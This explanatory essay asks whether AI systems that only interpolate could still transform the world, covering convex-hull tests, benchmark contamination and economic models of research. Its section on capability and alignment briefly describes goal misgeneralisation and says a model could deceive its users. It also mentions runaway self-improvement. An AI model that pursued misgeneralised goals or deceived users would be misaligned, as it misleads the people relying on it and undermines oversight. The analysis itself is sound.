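# Whether AI systems that only interpolate could still transform the world

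## What it would mean for AI to interpolate, and to be transformative

Interpolation is the estimation of an unknown value from known values on either side of it. Critics of artificial intelligence (AI) use the word to argue that neural networks, the kind of software behind chatbots, image generators and most other modern AI, can only fill in between or recombine the examples in their training data. Some of them conclude that AI cannot discover much, and so cannot become powerful enough to remake the economy or endanger anyone. Others accept the limit for the sake of argument but reject the conclusion, because most of the knowledge that makes people rich or dangerous is already common somewhere.

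### Learning from examples

A neural network is a long chain of simple arithmetic that uses adjustable numbers called weights. Large models have many billions of them. Training begins with random weights. A program runs an example through the network, compares the output with the right answer, and scores the error as a single number, the loss. It then calculates whether slightly increasing each weight would raise or lower the loss, and shifts each weight a little in the direction that lowers it. If *w* stands for all the weights and *L*(*w*) for the average loss over the examples, each step replaces *w* with *w* − η∇*L*(*w*), where ∇*L* is the list of slopes and η is a small step size. After enough repetitions, the errors become small. A language model learns this way to predict the next word, or piece of a word, in text that people wrote. Developers usually train it further by having it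 attempt tasks and reinforcing the attempts that score well.

This procedure fits the network's weights only to the examples. How the network handles a new input is a by-product of that fit, so it depends heavily on the training distribution, which is the range of situations the examples come from and how often each occurs. Frequency matters as much as range. A network that learned to drive from ten million miles of dry road and forty miles of ice has ice within its range but very few examples of how to drive on it. Graded practice makes it harder to say what the training data contained, because a model that attempts thousands of programming problems and learns from the results is training on situations that no human author wrote down.

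Suppose a trial finds that a drug lowers blood pressure by 4 points at 10 mg and by 12 points at 50 mg. A doctor who wants to estimate the effect of 30 mg can interpolate by drawing a straight line between the two results, which gives 8 points. Extending the line to 100 mg gives 22 points, but this is extrapolation, an estimate for a case outside the range of the examples. The doctor has much less reason to trust it, because the effect may level off at 13 points or the drug may be poisonous at that dose. The estimate for 30 mg could also be wrong, since it assumes that the body's response changes smoothly between the tested doses, and two measurements 40 mg apart can't confirm that. Even within the range of the examples, then, how far anyone can rely on interpolation depends on coverage, meaning how closely the training examples are spaced across the situations a system will meet.

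A dose is a single number, but a photograph or a page of text is thousands of numbers, which makes it harder to say what "between" means. The next section takes up that question.

### A narrow sense and a wide one

People who say that networks only interpolate may mean it in a narrow or a wide sense. In the narrow sense, a system interpolates when it answers a new case by filling in between similar cases from its training. In the wide sense, it also interpolates when it combines parts and concepts from its training data in new ways. Suppose a second trial has tested a second drug, and a patient now takes both. No one in either trial resembles this patient, so narrow interpolation cannot help. A system that interpolates in the wide sense could still combine textbook facts about each drug and about the liver enzyme that breaks down both, and warn of an interaction that no document in its training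 data mentions.

A purely interpolating system is one whose useful outputs never go beyond interpolation. A critic who believes that all networks are like this has to say whether they mean interpolation in the narrow or the wide sense. The narrow claim would severely limit what a machine could do, but a single useful new combination refutes it. The wide claim is much easier to defend, but it doesn't rule out machines doing the large part of engineering, medicine, law and military planning that consists of fitting known parts to new circumstances.

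The complaint that AI cannot "create new knowledge" involves a related confusion. In a December 2025 essay, the blogger Andy Masley took the phrase literally, using a traditional philosophical definition of knowledge as justified true belief. He asked Claude, a language model made by Anthropic, to estimate how many pieces of avocado toast from Washington restaurants would equal the cost of renovating the city's Union Station. The answer was roughly half a billion, with sources for each step. Masley now had a belief that was justified, apparently true, and very probably new to the world. Two web searches would have done as well, and his point was that new knowledge in this sense is easy to produce.

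Masley suggested that the critics are really talking about new concepts, and partly agreed with them. Masley found it hard to imagine a present-day network arriving at negative numbers if nothing in its training data hinted at them, and thought there was a good chance that language models will for this reason fall short of artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine able to perform any intellectual task that a person can. Such models still seemed useful to Masley, because they would have nearly every existing concept that text can express and could use those concepts to combine scattered information.

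The avocado example shows only that novelty is easy to produce, and a critic can reply that trivial novelty was never in dispute. The example is still useful because it shifts the question from whether an output is new to what kind of newness a given task requires.

The line between a new concept and a new combination is also hard to draw. A reader of Masley's essay objected that negative numbers themselves developed piecemeal over a long time, and that Einstein had antecedents. Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, a writer on AI risk who doubts that current methods will soon produce general intelligence, met the same difficulty when proposing a test of whether a model could come to reason with angular momentum, the physicist's measure of rotational motion, after everything connected with it was removed from the training data. On reflection, the proposal seemed confused, because it was unclear whether the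 cross product should be removed too. Textbooks now use this operation on vectors to define angular momentum, but physicists had worked on angular momentum in detail well before anyone made the cross product explicit. Benson-Tilsen concluded that most concepts are large and "smeared out" in intellectual history. If so, wide interpolation has no sharp boundary, and some of what looks like pure invention in hindsight may fall within it.

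### What counts as transformative

Holden Karnofsky (2016), in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, gave "transformative" the meaning it has in this debate. Karnofsky was writing for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation that has since changed its name to Coefficient Giving, and wanted a term for AI that brings about "a transition comparable to (or more significant than) the agricultural or industrial revolution". Since that left much to judgement, Karnofsky added a more detailed version, which AI can satisfy in any of these ways:

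- It can do everything that human scientists do, unaided, in developing some other technology that goes on to drive such a transition.
- It can perform, unaided and at a cost similar to that of human workers, the tasks that in 2016 made up most of the world's full-time jobs or more than half of its wages.
- It is itself the driving technology, as advanced surveillance or autonomous weapons might be.

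Only the first of these obviously calls for new ideas, and perhaps not in every case. People already know how to do the jobs of 2016, so a machine could do them all without inventing anything. Karnofsky meant the definition to be this permissive, and wrote that AI could count as transformative "despite lacking many abilities humans have". Other terms are less permissive. *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) points out that talk of "human-level AI" or AGI implies that the systems worth worrying about are the human-like or very general ones. Some economists lean the same way even when they use Karnofsky's word. *Introduction for “The Economics of Transformative AI”*, by Agrawal, Brynjolfsson and Korinek, opens with the prospect of machines that match or exceed human cognition in virtually all domains. If "transformative" meant that, a system that only interpolates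 would probably fail to qualify by definition.

The threshold is nonetheless very high. In *What Open Philanthropy Means by “Transformative AI”*, Luke Muehlhauser complained that most readers took the phrase to mean something much smaller, like the "fourth industrial revolution" discussed at business conferences. He charted six measures of human well-being and empowerment across recorded history, and the change that followed the industrial revolution dwarfed the effects of the Black Death, the Scientific Revolution and both world wars. The *ETAI White Paper* (2024), on the economics of transformative AI, adopts Karnofsky's definition and adds that the transition would take much less time than its predecessors.

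Growth rates are one way to measure this. For most of history, income per person barely grew. In rich countries it has long grown at roughly 2% a year, which doubles it every 35 years. A second jump like that might mean growth of 20% a year, which doubles income in under four years. Over 25 years, an economy growing at 2% becomes about two-thirds richer, while one growing at 20% becomes about 95 times as rich. Growth many times faster than 2% is called explosive growth.

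This reading is stricter than Karnofsky's list. If AI took over a large share of existing work, doubled output per person over thirty years beyond what would have happened anyway, and then produced no further gains, growth would run at about 4.4% a year for those thirty years and then return to 2%. That would be an upheaval, and it might well meet Karnofsky's criterion about jobs, but a one-time rise in output is far short of explosive growth. The reading also misses anything that shifts power without raising output. A government that used AI to watch every citizen could transform a country even if its economy didn't grow. *A Research Agenda for the Economics of Transformative AI*, by Brynjolfsson, Korinek and Agrawal, accordingly lists decision-making power and safety risks beside economic growth among its nine "Grand Challenges".

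### The critics' inference and the reply

The reassuring argument has two steps. Networks only interpolate; a system that only interpolates cannot become powerful enough to be dangerous; therefore networks cannot. The reply leaves the first step alone and attacks the second:

1. Most economically valuable tasks, and most of the tasks that a person or a state would have to carry out to do great harm, lie within what people already know how to do.
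2. Interpolation, at least in the wide sense, covers those tasks.
3. The tasks that it does not cover do not hold back the rest.
4. So a limit on novelty would leave most of the value and most of the danger in place, and offers little reassurance.

Premise 3 often goes unstated, though the argument needs it more for economic transformation than for harm. An economy transforms only if a great many tasks change together, so a few that don't change can prevent the transformation. But one dangerous project that needs no new idea is enough to refute the claim that interpolating systems are safe.

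A commenter on TsviBT (2023), *Views on when AGI comes and on strategy to reduce existential risk*, a forum post by Benson-Tilsen, gave a blunt version of the reply. The commenter had once thought that language models' inability to pick up new concepts from a few examples was a big obstacle to very powerful AI, but no longer did. The commenter argued that powerful new concepts that matter for practical and strategic reasoning are rarely invented and spread slowly through society. Skilful use of concepts already described in books should therefore be enough for far superhuman strategy, and even for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design better AI systems, which design better ones in turn. The commenter added that models without an efficient way to learn concepts could still learn them clumsily, by trying out candidate ideas in simulations, checking them against reality, and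 retraining on the ones that survived.

The comment is an argument from plausibility and offers no measurements. It also conflates two conclusions. The first, that existing concepts are enough for great practical power, is a modest extension of the fact that people use them to exercise such power every day. The second, that they are enough for unlimited self-improvement, is much bolder, because AI research might be exactly the field where a lack of new concepts limits progress. A reply to the comment disputed its premise that language models were skilled users of existing concepts.

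Benson-Tilsen has since reported hearing the bolder claim from several people, who say that the "convex hull" of existing concepts (loosely, everything that lies between them) is enough to set off runaway improvement, and gave a reason to doubt it. A computer program might spend half its running time on one component and a quarter on each of two others. Cutting the first component from 50% of the original time to 1% makes the program nearly twice as fast, but cutting it further, to 0.1%, achieves almost nothing, because the other two take as long as before. Similarly, if AI speeds up only the short, common parts of research, where feedback is clear, the long and unusual parts, including really new ideas, will limit how fast research can go.

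This is an objection to premise 3, and it is a much stronger argument against runaway self-improvement than against large economic effects. Benson-Tilsen would be surprised if AI did not eliminate millions of jobs within ten years. The 2023 post already allowed for transformative AI that is not AGI. Its example was a fairly narrow system that searches through arrangements of atoms until it finds a way to manufacture with atomic precision. According to the post, such a system would threaten human existence without being able to think about much else.

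### Capability and alignment

All of this concerns what AI systems *can* do. The claim that networks will not pursue harmful goals in unfamiliar situations is separate, because it concerns what they will try to do. It belongs to alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the aims their makers intend. The two are easy to confuse because unfamiliar situations can cause failures of either ability or alignment.

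Suppose a warehouse robot learns to take parcels to the loading bay in a building where the bay is always beside the north door. In a new building with the bay on the south side, it might crash into the shelves. That is a failure of capability, and a robot this clumsy poses little threat. Or it might avoid every obstacle and deliver the parcels to the north door. The robot is still skilled but pursues the wrong goal, which researchers call goal misgeneralisation. A limit on novelty makes the first failure more likely but doesn't guarantee against the second.

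Researchers disagree about how much of the trouble is a matter of capability and how much is a matter of alignment. Roman Leventov, commenting on the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research, argued that failures outside the training distribution have much more to do with capabilities than with alignment, at least for the long-term risk from superintelligent AI. Robert Kirk, a co-author of the post under discussion, replied that its main point was about capability, since a model that learns only from a fixed body of data may stay confused about cause and effect however large it grows. In Kirk's example, ice cream and shorts go together in the data, so a model can predict one from the other, but giving someone an ice cream will not make them put on shorts. A system can therefore interpolate well when predicting and still fail when it acts, although one that also learns by acting,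 through graded practice, gets some of the evidence that passive data lacks.

The reply to the critics does not depend on what machines want. If a purely interpolating system can carry out a dangerous project, a person with bad intentions can order it to do so, even if it obeys faithfully. Conversely, a machine incapable of novelty might still deceive its users, because human writing is full of deception and a network can produce more without leaving its training distribution.

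The next section examines the critics' first step, that networks only interpolate, and how anyone could tell. The section on AI's scientific discoveries returns to that claim. The section on dense coverage tests premise 2, that interpolation covers the tasks that matter, for the narrow sense of interpolation, and the section on recombination tests it for the wide sense. The sections on routine research and routine labour examine premises 1 and 3 together by considering how much of the work is already known and whether the remainder holds everything else back. The section on known methods considers whether premise 1 is true of danger as well as of economic value, and the last section weighs the conclusion.

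## How to tell whether a system is interpolating

Researchers have mostly defined "between" for photographs and text using a concept from geometry, the convex hull. The convex hull of the training examples is the set of all their weighted averages, with nonnegative weights that sum to one. For two doses, it is the range from one to the other, and for dots on a sheet of paper, it is the area inside a rubber band stretched around them. By this definition, a system interpolates when a new case falls inside the hull and extrapolates when it falls outside.

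### The hull in many dimensions

Suppose one trial gave some patients 10 mg of a drug and others 50 mg, and a second trial did the same with a different drug. On a chart with one axis for each drug, the four groups are the corners of a region called their convex hull. A patient who takes 20 mg of both drugs falls inside the hull. A patient who takes 40 mg of both falls outside, although neither dose is higher than the trials tested. No one in either trial took both drugs, so the results give no evidence of how the drugs interact in either patient. A prediction inside the hull can therefore be unreliable, even in two dimensions.

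As the number of dimensions grows, a new point becomes very unlikely to fall inside the convex hull of the training data. A point lies outside the hull exactly when some weighted sum of its coordinates is higher than the same sum for every training example. If a clinic measured only height and weight, few new patients would exceed all earlier patients on any such sum, but with a hundred measurements per patient, nearly every new patient would exceed them on at least one.

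In 1988, the mathematicians Imre Bárány and Zoltán Füredi showed that if fewer than about 2^(*d*/2)/*d* points are scattered evenly through a ball in *d* dimensions, almost certainly every one of them is a corner of their convex hull. For *d* = 100, that threshold is 2^50/100, or about 11 trillion points. With any smaller sample, a new point will almost certainly fall outside the sample's hull.

*Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation* (Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun, 2021) brought this theorem into the debate about neural networks but overstated it. The paper claims that once a sample passes the threshold, its hull almost surely contains a new point. Passing the threshold only means that at least one point in the sample lies inside the hull of the rest, and it takes far more data for the hull to contain a typical new point. *Phase transition for the volume of high-dimensional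 random polytopes* (Bonnet, Kabluchko and Turchi, 2019) proved that with (*d*/(2*x*))^(*d*/2) points, the chance that a new point falls inside the hull approaches e^(−*x*) as *d* grows. An even chance requires *x* to be about 0.69, which in 100 dimensions means roughly 10^93 points, more than there are atoms in the observable universe. The correction strengthens the case made by Balestriero and colleagues, because interpolation requires even more data than they claimed.

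Real images do not fill a ball evenly, so Balestriero and colleagues also measured what share of test images fell inside the hull of the training images in three standard collections: MNIST (handwritten digits), CIFAR (tiny colour photographs) and ImageNet (larger photographs). As they compared the images on more pixels, the share fell almost to zero long before they had used all the pixels. They then repeated the test in feature space, the internal coordinates in which a trained network represents its inputs. Their network described each image by 512 features, from which they picked some at random. With 10 features, 90% to 95% of test images fell inside the hull. With 20, the share was 52% for MNIST, 21% for CIFAR and 26% for ImageNet, and with 30 it was 14%, 0% and 1%. Using all 512 could not raise these shares, because a point inside the hull on every feature is also inside it on any 30.

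They concluded that successful networks extrapolate almost all the time, and that the hull doesn't indicate how well a network will do on new inputs. The second conclusion is more useful. The first does little to refute the critics, because it counts even classifying one more photograph of a cat as extrapolation. Yousefzadeh (2021), in *Deep Learning Generalization and the Convex Hull of Training Sets*, measured how far outside the hull the test images were. The farthest one in CIFAR lay about 3,500 units from the hull, while two training images were on average 4,838 units apart. Yousefzadeh therefore distinguished moderate extrapolation, which stays within the scope of the data, from leaving that scope altogether, as a network trained on shoes would if someone asked it to find tumours in a liver scan. Critics have the second kind in mind.

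*The Novelty Horizon H_N* (2026) still treats the hull of the training examples as a limit. It predicts that language models will "fail catastrophically" on tasks whose combination of parameters lies outside the hull, and cites a short-circuit experiment whose data a model could not reproduce. This rule might be informative for a device with three or four settings, but for anything with as many dimensions as a page of text, it would predict failure on nearly every task.

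### Choosing the coordinates

Balestriero and colleagues had shown with artificial data that new points on a single curve through many dimensions still fell outside the convex hull of the earlier points, much as a town can lie between two others on a winding road but far from the straight line joining them. Bonnasse-Gahot (2022), in *Interpolation, extrapolation, and local generalization in common neural networks*, replied that one should measure along the curve to decide whether a point lies between others.

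Bonnasse-Gahot's experiment used small networks that classified MNIST digits and CIFAR photographs. In these networks, the last layer before the decision represents each image as 128 numbers. A second network, an autoencoder, compressed those numbers to 2, 4, 8 or 16, then rebuilt approximations of the original 128. Bonnasse-Gahot fed the rebuilt numbers back into the classifier. If it performed as well as before, the compressed version must have kept everything the classifier needed, and 8 numbers or even 4 were enough. In that compressed space, nearly all the test images fell inside the hull of the training images, compared with about half when 16 numbers were used.

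This does not contradict the earlier counts, which concerned the uncompressed layers. *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (Freeborn, 2026) suggests that both sides are probably right, since most predictions are close to interpolation along the curved surface on which natural data lie but are extrapolation by the hull test. However, much of the high share inside the hull comes from compression itself. Ten features picked at random had already put over 90% of images inside, so a high share in four or eight dimensions isn't surprising. With enough compression, nearly everything becomes interpolation. A network that reduces each image to one score for "cat" will give nearly every new image a score between the lowest and highest it gave in training. Similarly, a physicist who reduces a strange problem to a familiar equation has found coordinates in which it lies among old problems.

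Bonnasse-Gahot also found that, in the 16-number version, where half the test images were inside the hull and half outside, distance to the nearest training image predicted whether a network answered correctly. The effect was strongest in the best networks. Hull membership was an unreliable guide. Networks usually got images right if they were just outside the hull but close to a training example, while they often got images wrong if they were inside the hull but far from any example. The main exception was a group of networks that performed poorly. These were simple image classifiers, and language models may behave differently, but the result suggests measuring coverage rather than hull membership.

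### Directions in which the data never vary

Distance alone misses one kind of novelty. If every patient in a trial took the drug on an empty stomach, a doctor who wants to know its effect after a meal is asking about something that did not vary in the trial. *Interpolation, Extrapolation, Hyperpolation* (Ord, 2024) calls such cases hyperpolation. It defines the three terms using the convex hull and the affine hull, which also allows negative weights as long as the weights sum to one. For two points, the convex hull is the segment between them and the affine hull is the whole line through them. Interpolation stays within the convex hull, extrapolation leaves it but stays within the affine hull, and hyperpolation leaves both.

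It seems impossible to say anything about a direction in which no one has looked, but Ord has a neat example. Scientists measure a wavy curve along a line and find that it fits

*f*(*x*) = cos(√(*x*² + 400)).

The 400 looks arbitrary. But 400 is 20², and √(*x*² + *y*²) is the distance of a point from the centre of a plane. Replacing 400 with *y*² gives

*f*(*x*, *y*) = cos(√(*x*² + *y*²)),

which is the pattern of circular ripples around a pebble dropped in a pool. The original curve is the shape that those ripples make against a straight wall 20 units from the centre. The whole surface is simpler than the slice, since it has lost an unexplained constant, and Ord treats that simplicity as the reason to believe in it.

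Ord accepts that the data do not settle which surface is right, because infinitely many surfaces contain the same curve. One could put *y* itself in place of 400, or repeat the curve unchanged in the new direction. A commenter on *Interpolation, Extrapolation, Hyperpolation*, a forum post about the paper, objected that there are reasonable ways to interpolate between any set of points, whereas the paper shows hyperpolation only for a few curves that happen to be slices of something simpler. The only method that always works is repeating the curve, which is trivial. Another commenter answered that the crudest kind of interpolation is just as trivial, and that better methods come from assumptions about the function. That is fair, but hyperpolation depends much more on those assumptions. The ripple example works because one direction across a pool is like any other, but data on doses taken on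 an empty stomach give no reason to treat food and dose as interchangeable.

Even these labels depend on how the data is written. Freeborn recounts an experiment by Gary Marcus, a psychologist and prominent critic of deep learning, who trained a small network to return whatever number it received, using only even numbers. It handled nearby even numbers but produced nonsense for odd ones. This was a failure to interpolate on the number line, where 7 lies between 6 and 8. In binary, every even number ends in 0, so an odd number changes a digit that was constant in the training examples, and the same mistake counts as a failure to hyperpolate. Ord describes a success that is similarly ambiguous. Some models turn a photograph into a short video, adding the dimension of time. But developers trained these models on many videos, so relative to the training data they are probably interpolating and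 extrapolating.

In 2024, Ord took the apparent lack of new results in mathematics or science from general-purpose models as a hint that they hyperpolate badly. Such results now exist, and the section on scientific discoveries covers what kind of novelty they contain.

### Measuring distance for language models

Extrapolation can be defined as a matter of degree, without a border between it and interpolation. *Perturbation is All You Need for Extrapolating Language Models* (2026) defines "extrapolation uncertainty" as how badly any model of a given type could do on text at most a distance δ from its training range, if it had learned that range perfectly. This uncertainty is zero at δ = 0 and grows with δ. It starts at zero because the definition assumes perfect learning, whereas real models see only scattered examples and learn them imperfectly. The definition is still useful because researchers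 can try to trace in experiments how the uncertainty rises with distance.

Thomas, Block and Goldblum (2026), in *LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem*, used time as the distance between training and test data. Using three large collections of web text, they trained separate small language models of 411 million weights, each on a single year's text, and tested each model on every other year. Because some years are harder to predict than others, they compared each result with that of a model trained on the test year itself. The extra error grew smoothly with the number of years between training and test, with no sudden jump at the edge of the training data. It grew faster when the test year came after the training year than when it came before.

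Dates are a crude measure, though. The same researchers tested two versions of GPT-5.6, an OpenAI model, on questions from different years. Scores were lower for later years on a task about which papers a scientific article cites, but higher for later years on questions about the news.

Sharma and Chopra (2026), in *EsoLang-Bench*, found a much sharper drop. They gave 80 programming problems to five leading models of early 2026, first in Python and JavaScript and then in five languages that enthusiasts designed to be awkward. One has only eight commands, and another has programs that read like theatrical dialogue. All five languages can express any computation, so the problems remain solvable. The number of public projects in each language roughly indicates how much of it the models saw in training.

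| Language | Public GitHub projects | Best score by any model |
|---|---|---|
| Python | 684,596 | 100% |
| JavaScript | 648,084 | 100% |
| Brainfuck | 2,028 | 6.2% |
| Whitespace | 125 | 0% |
| Befunge-98 | 86 | 11.2% |
| Unlambda | 25 | 1.2% |
| Shakespeare | 11 | 2.5% |

The models were given each language's full documentation, and adding three worked examples raised their scores by less than one percentage point on average. Sharma and Chopra attribute the collapse in scores to unfamiliarity. But scores among the five odd languages don't follow the project counts. Befunge-98 did best with 86 projects, and Brainfuck did worse with over twenty times as many. These languages are also hard by design, and a person who knew only Python would struggle with them too. Even when the models could see the errors from running their code, they had at most five attempts at each problem, far fewer than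 a programming agent normally makes. So the experiment shows that a model can use an algorithm perfectly in one notation and hardly at all in another, but not how much of the gap comes from scarce data.

All such tests assume that the tester knows what the training data lacks, which is hard to establish. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) examined Olmo 3, a language model whose makers publish its training data. They searched all of the later-stage data and 1% of the rest for "semantic duplicates", items worded differently from a test question but so similar that learning to solve one is enough to solve the other. They found at least one for every problem in MBPP, a test of basic Python, and for 76% of the problems in a set from the programming contest site CodeForces. The best standard filter for removing test questions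 from training data caught 6.5% of the duplicates.

Training the model on duplicates of half the puzzles in a reasoning test raised its accuracy on the other half from 66% to between 86% and 88%. With duplicates at the rate estimated for ordinary training data, about 4 duplicates of each question per 10,000 examples, accuracy on unseen puzzles still rose by 10 to 11 points across three models. Scores on a related test did not change in the main experiment, but the model was close to guessing on that test, so this is weak evidence that the skill was narrow. In programming, some of the gain carried over to a second test.

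Spiesberger and colleagues also trained the model on the items whose text an automatic measure rated most similar to the puzzles, excluding duplicates, and accuracy barely changed. Training on items with a similar method of solution helped a great deal, but similarity in subject did not. A high score on unfamiliar-looking questions is therefore poor evidence of extrapolation unless someone can search the training data, which the leading companies do not publish. Spiesberger and colleagues also warn against dismissing the gains on such tests, which they consider partly shallow but real.

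### What "purely interpolating" can mean

The claim that a system "only interpolates" is informative only if the critic names the training examples and the measure of distance before looking at the results, and then makes a claim about accuracy. Almost every network that works succeeds on some cases outside the convex hull of its raw training inputs, so the claim would be false of nearly all of them if interpolating meant succeeding only inside that hull. A looser definition, which requires only that some coordinates exist in which new cases lie among old ones, would make the claim true of every network and every person.

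In the narrow sense, a purely interpolating system depends on similar training examples for its accuracy, and does no better than guessing when the nearest examples are far away. In the wide sense, distance is measured from known parts and methods instead of whole examples, and the system fails when a task needs a part that its training data does not contain. A system that reliably succeeds beyond either limit is not purely interpolating in that sense. Few real systems will be exactly at the limit, so a curve of accuracy against distance is more informative than a yes-or-no answer.

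People do not automatically count as interpolators under the narrow definition. Freeborn contrasts Tycho Brahe with Johannes Kepler. Brahe recorded where Mars had been and could predict where it would be by filling in between observations. Kepler found that the planet moves on an ellipse with the Sun at one focus and could calculate its position from that rule, so his accuracy no longer depended on having an observation close by. Interpolation is harder to rule out under the wide definition, because Greek geometers had described the ellipse many centuries earlier, and one could call Kepler's discovery a new use of a known part. The claim that a system interpolates in this wide sense has content only if its defenders list the parts in advance and say how finely they divide them.

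Language models already provide some evidence against the narrow claim. *Elicitation Matters* (2026) reports giving a language model a few points from a bell curve, all from a small range of inputs, and asking for the curve's value at vastly larger inputs. In all three cases the model correctly answered with values close to zero. The test is easy, since assuming that a flattening curve stays flat gives the same answer. If the model did recognise the bell curve, it went far beyond the points it was given by using a shape common in textbooks, and the wide claim allows that.

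The strange programming languages raise a different problem, this time for the critics' opponents. The models knew the algorithms and had the manuals, which is everything the wide definition requires, yet they failed nearly every problem. Describing a system as "purely interpolating" sets only an upper limit on what it can do. The argument that such systems could transform the world also requires that they reliably succeed at the ordinary tasks within that limit.

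## Dense coverage: answering from nearby examples

Even a system that interpolates in the narrow sense can be useful if it has enough examples that every new case is close to one of them. Its value depends on how much answers change from one case to the next and on who supplies the examples. Economists have built a simple model of both factors.

### The value of a nearby answer

Carnehl and Schneider (2021), in *A Quest for Knowledge*, place all the questions in a field along a line, with similar questions close together. In one example, each question asks for the shape of a protein, and the proteins are arranged by the similarity of their chemical sequences. They model the answers as a random walk, so between two questions a distance *s* apart, the answer changes by a random amount whose average is zero and whose variance (the average of its square) is *s*. Neighbouring questions therefore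 have similar answers, while distant ones may not.

Knowledge consists of the points on the line where someone has found the answer. Between two such points a distance *X* apart, the best guess lies on the straight line joining their answers, like the doctor's estimate for 30 mg. At distance *d* from one of the points, the guess has a variance of

σ² = *d*(*X* − *d*)/*X*.

This uncertainty, σ², is zero at both ends of the gap and reaches its maximum, *X*/4, in the middle. Acting on the guess yields 1 − σ²/*q* on average, where *q* measures how much error people can tolerate, and doing nothing yields zero. People therefore act only if σ² is at most *q*, and they act on every question in a gap only if *X* is at most 4*q*.

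Take *q* = 1 and a stretch of the line of length 4. The average uncertainty across a gap of length *X* is *X*/6, so the average payoff is 1 − *X*/6, as long as no gap is longer than 4.

| Known points on the stretch | Gap between them | Average payoff | Total payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 (the ends only) | 4 | 1/3 | 4/3 |
| 3 | 2 | 2/3 | 8/3 |
| 5 | 1 | 5/6 | 10/3 |

Adding one point in the middle doubles the benefit. The next two points together add only half as much as that one did, because most of the uncertainty is already gone.

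Beyond the last known point, there is no second answer to limit the error, so the uncertainty equals the distance from that point. The gain therefore falls steadily from 1 to zero at distance *q*, and people do nothing beyond that. The total gain from the whole unexplored side is the area of a triangle, *q*/2, which is 1/2 in this example. The total gain from the covered stretch rises to as much as 4 as its gaps shrink.

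The random walk model makes prediction outside the known data look especially hard, because a random walk contains no law to discover. If the position of Mars had followed a random walk, Kepler could not have found an ellipse. The model fairly represents narrow interpolation, in which a system can rely only on closeness to known cases, but it understates what a system that finds rules could do.

### Who finds new points

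*A Quest for AI Knowledge* (Gans, 2025) adds an AI tool to this model. The tool perfectly answers every question in any gap no longer than its range, *X*_A, but gives no help in longer gaps or beyond the last known point. This assumption is more favorable to AI than the straight-line guess. On the stretch of length 4, a tool with a range of 4 would raise the total payoff from 4/3 to 4 without any new discoveries. Gans's example is AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins from those of known ones.

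Such a tool never moves the frontier, so scientists still have to, and Gans asked how the tool would affect which questions they choose. Scientists in the model earn rewards in proportion to how much a discovery improves other people's decisions. Without AI, a discovery at distance *d* beyond the frontier is worth *d* − *d*²/(6*q*), which is highest at *d* = 3*q*. If the tool can fill the new gap, the same discovery is worth *d*, because every decision within the gap becomes perfect.

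If research costs almost nothing and *q* is 1, scientists without AI take steps of 3, each worth 1.5. An AI tool with a range of 1 would not change that, because a step short enough for the tool would be worth only 1. If the range is 2, scientists shorten their steps to 2, because each is now worth 2. If the range is 5, they lengthen their steps to 5. Moderately capable AI therefore makes research less adventurous, while very capable AI makes it more adventurous. Gans calls this "working to the AI".

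Bold discoveries also become more valuable in this model. A discovery may lie too far from existing knowledge for the tool to fill the gap between them. If the gap is no longer than twice the tool's range, one more discovery in the middle lets the tool fill all of it. Gans concludes that good interpolating tools give funders more reason to support very novel projects. But in another version of the paper, where AI assists scientists as well as decision-makers, Gans found that giving scientists these tools encourages them to consolidate areas already known.

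The effect on economic growth is less settled. Two versions of the abstract for Gans's *Growth in AI Knowledge* (2025) reach opposite conclusions. In one, AI that covers wide gaps draws researchers towards distant questions and speeds up long-run growth. In the other, such AI slows growth even though it makes people more productive immediately. Because the AI can answer questions across wide gaps, researchers have less reason to fill them, so they spread out and knowledge becomes sparser. New ideas then become harder to find, if they come more easily where knowledge is dense. AI with a modest range has the opposite effect, since it rewards researchers for keeping their discoveries close together. This version also finds that a monopoly supplier of AI could improve welfare by restricting its use.

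Whether the effect is positive or negative therefore depends on modelling choices, such as whether research benefits more from dense knowledge or from distant exploration. Mi, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Brain*, found a similar trap using a different model, in which AI condenses existing knowledge for human researchers. This saves effort but filters out details that would later have proved useful. In the model, faster AI progress helps innovation when knowledge is very scarce or very abundant, but can slow it in between. There is some evidence of such side effects outside these models. *May 2025 Updates* (2025), from New Thing Under the Sun, a running review of research on innovation, describes studies in which better prediction tools, from gene maps to AI, slowed the growth of knowledge by leading researchers to narrow their work.

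In Gans's model of research, the interpolating tool makes a step beyond the frontier more valuable if the gap it opens is short enough for the tool to fill, but the tool makes no discoveries itself. The frontier advances only as fast as people extend it, so this route alone gives little reason to expect explosive growth.

### Paying for coverage

Most of the examples that AI developers lack concern ordinary tasks that people already know how to do, so developers can get them without waiting for scientists. They can collect more recordings of people doing these tasks, generate synthetic data (examples produced by a computer), or build practice environments, which are simulated workplaces where a system attempts tasks and receives a score.

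Synthetic data widens coverage only if the answers come from something other than the system's own guesses. In the random-walk model, a system that fills the middle of a gap with its straight-line guess and then trains on that guess is as uncertain as before. A physics simulator can add a real point, and so can a test suite that checks whether a program works. Practice environments need a checker of this kind, which is anything that can distinguish good answers from bad ones. This makes them much easier to build for programming than for managing a difficult colleague.

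The number of examples required can rise steeply. Halving the gaps between points along a single line takes about twice as many points. If cases vary independently in ten ways, halving the gaps in every direction takes about 2¹⁰ = 1,024 times as many. Developers can avoid much of this increase because real cases often vary in fewer ways than their raw descriptions suggest. Four or eight numbers, for example, were enough to describe the digit images.

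Self-driving cars show how many examples dense coverage can require. *Epicycles All The Way Down* (Krishnan, 2025) describes their development as a painful process of fixing unusual cases one after another. By Krishnan's figures, a person learns to drive in about 50 hours of instruction, whereas Waymo had driven 20 million real miles and 10 billion simulated ones by 2019. Tesla has collected about 6 billion real miles. At an average of 30 miles an hour, 50 hours is 1,500 miles, so Waymo's cars had driven over 13,000 times as many real miles as a learner and still had unusual cases left to fix.

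The comparison overstates how quickly people learn to drive, because a learner already has at least sixteen years of practice at seeing, moving and guessing what other people will do. It also ignores the main economic advantage of software, that every car can use the same training. Spread over 13,000 cars, 20 million miles come to about 1,500 miles each, no more than a human learner needs. Waymo now carries paying passengers in several American cities with nobody at the wheel, so coverage that requires a lot of driving can be good enough for a difficult physical job.

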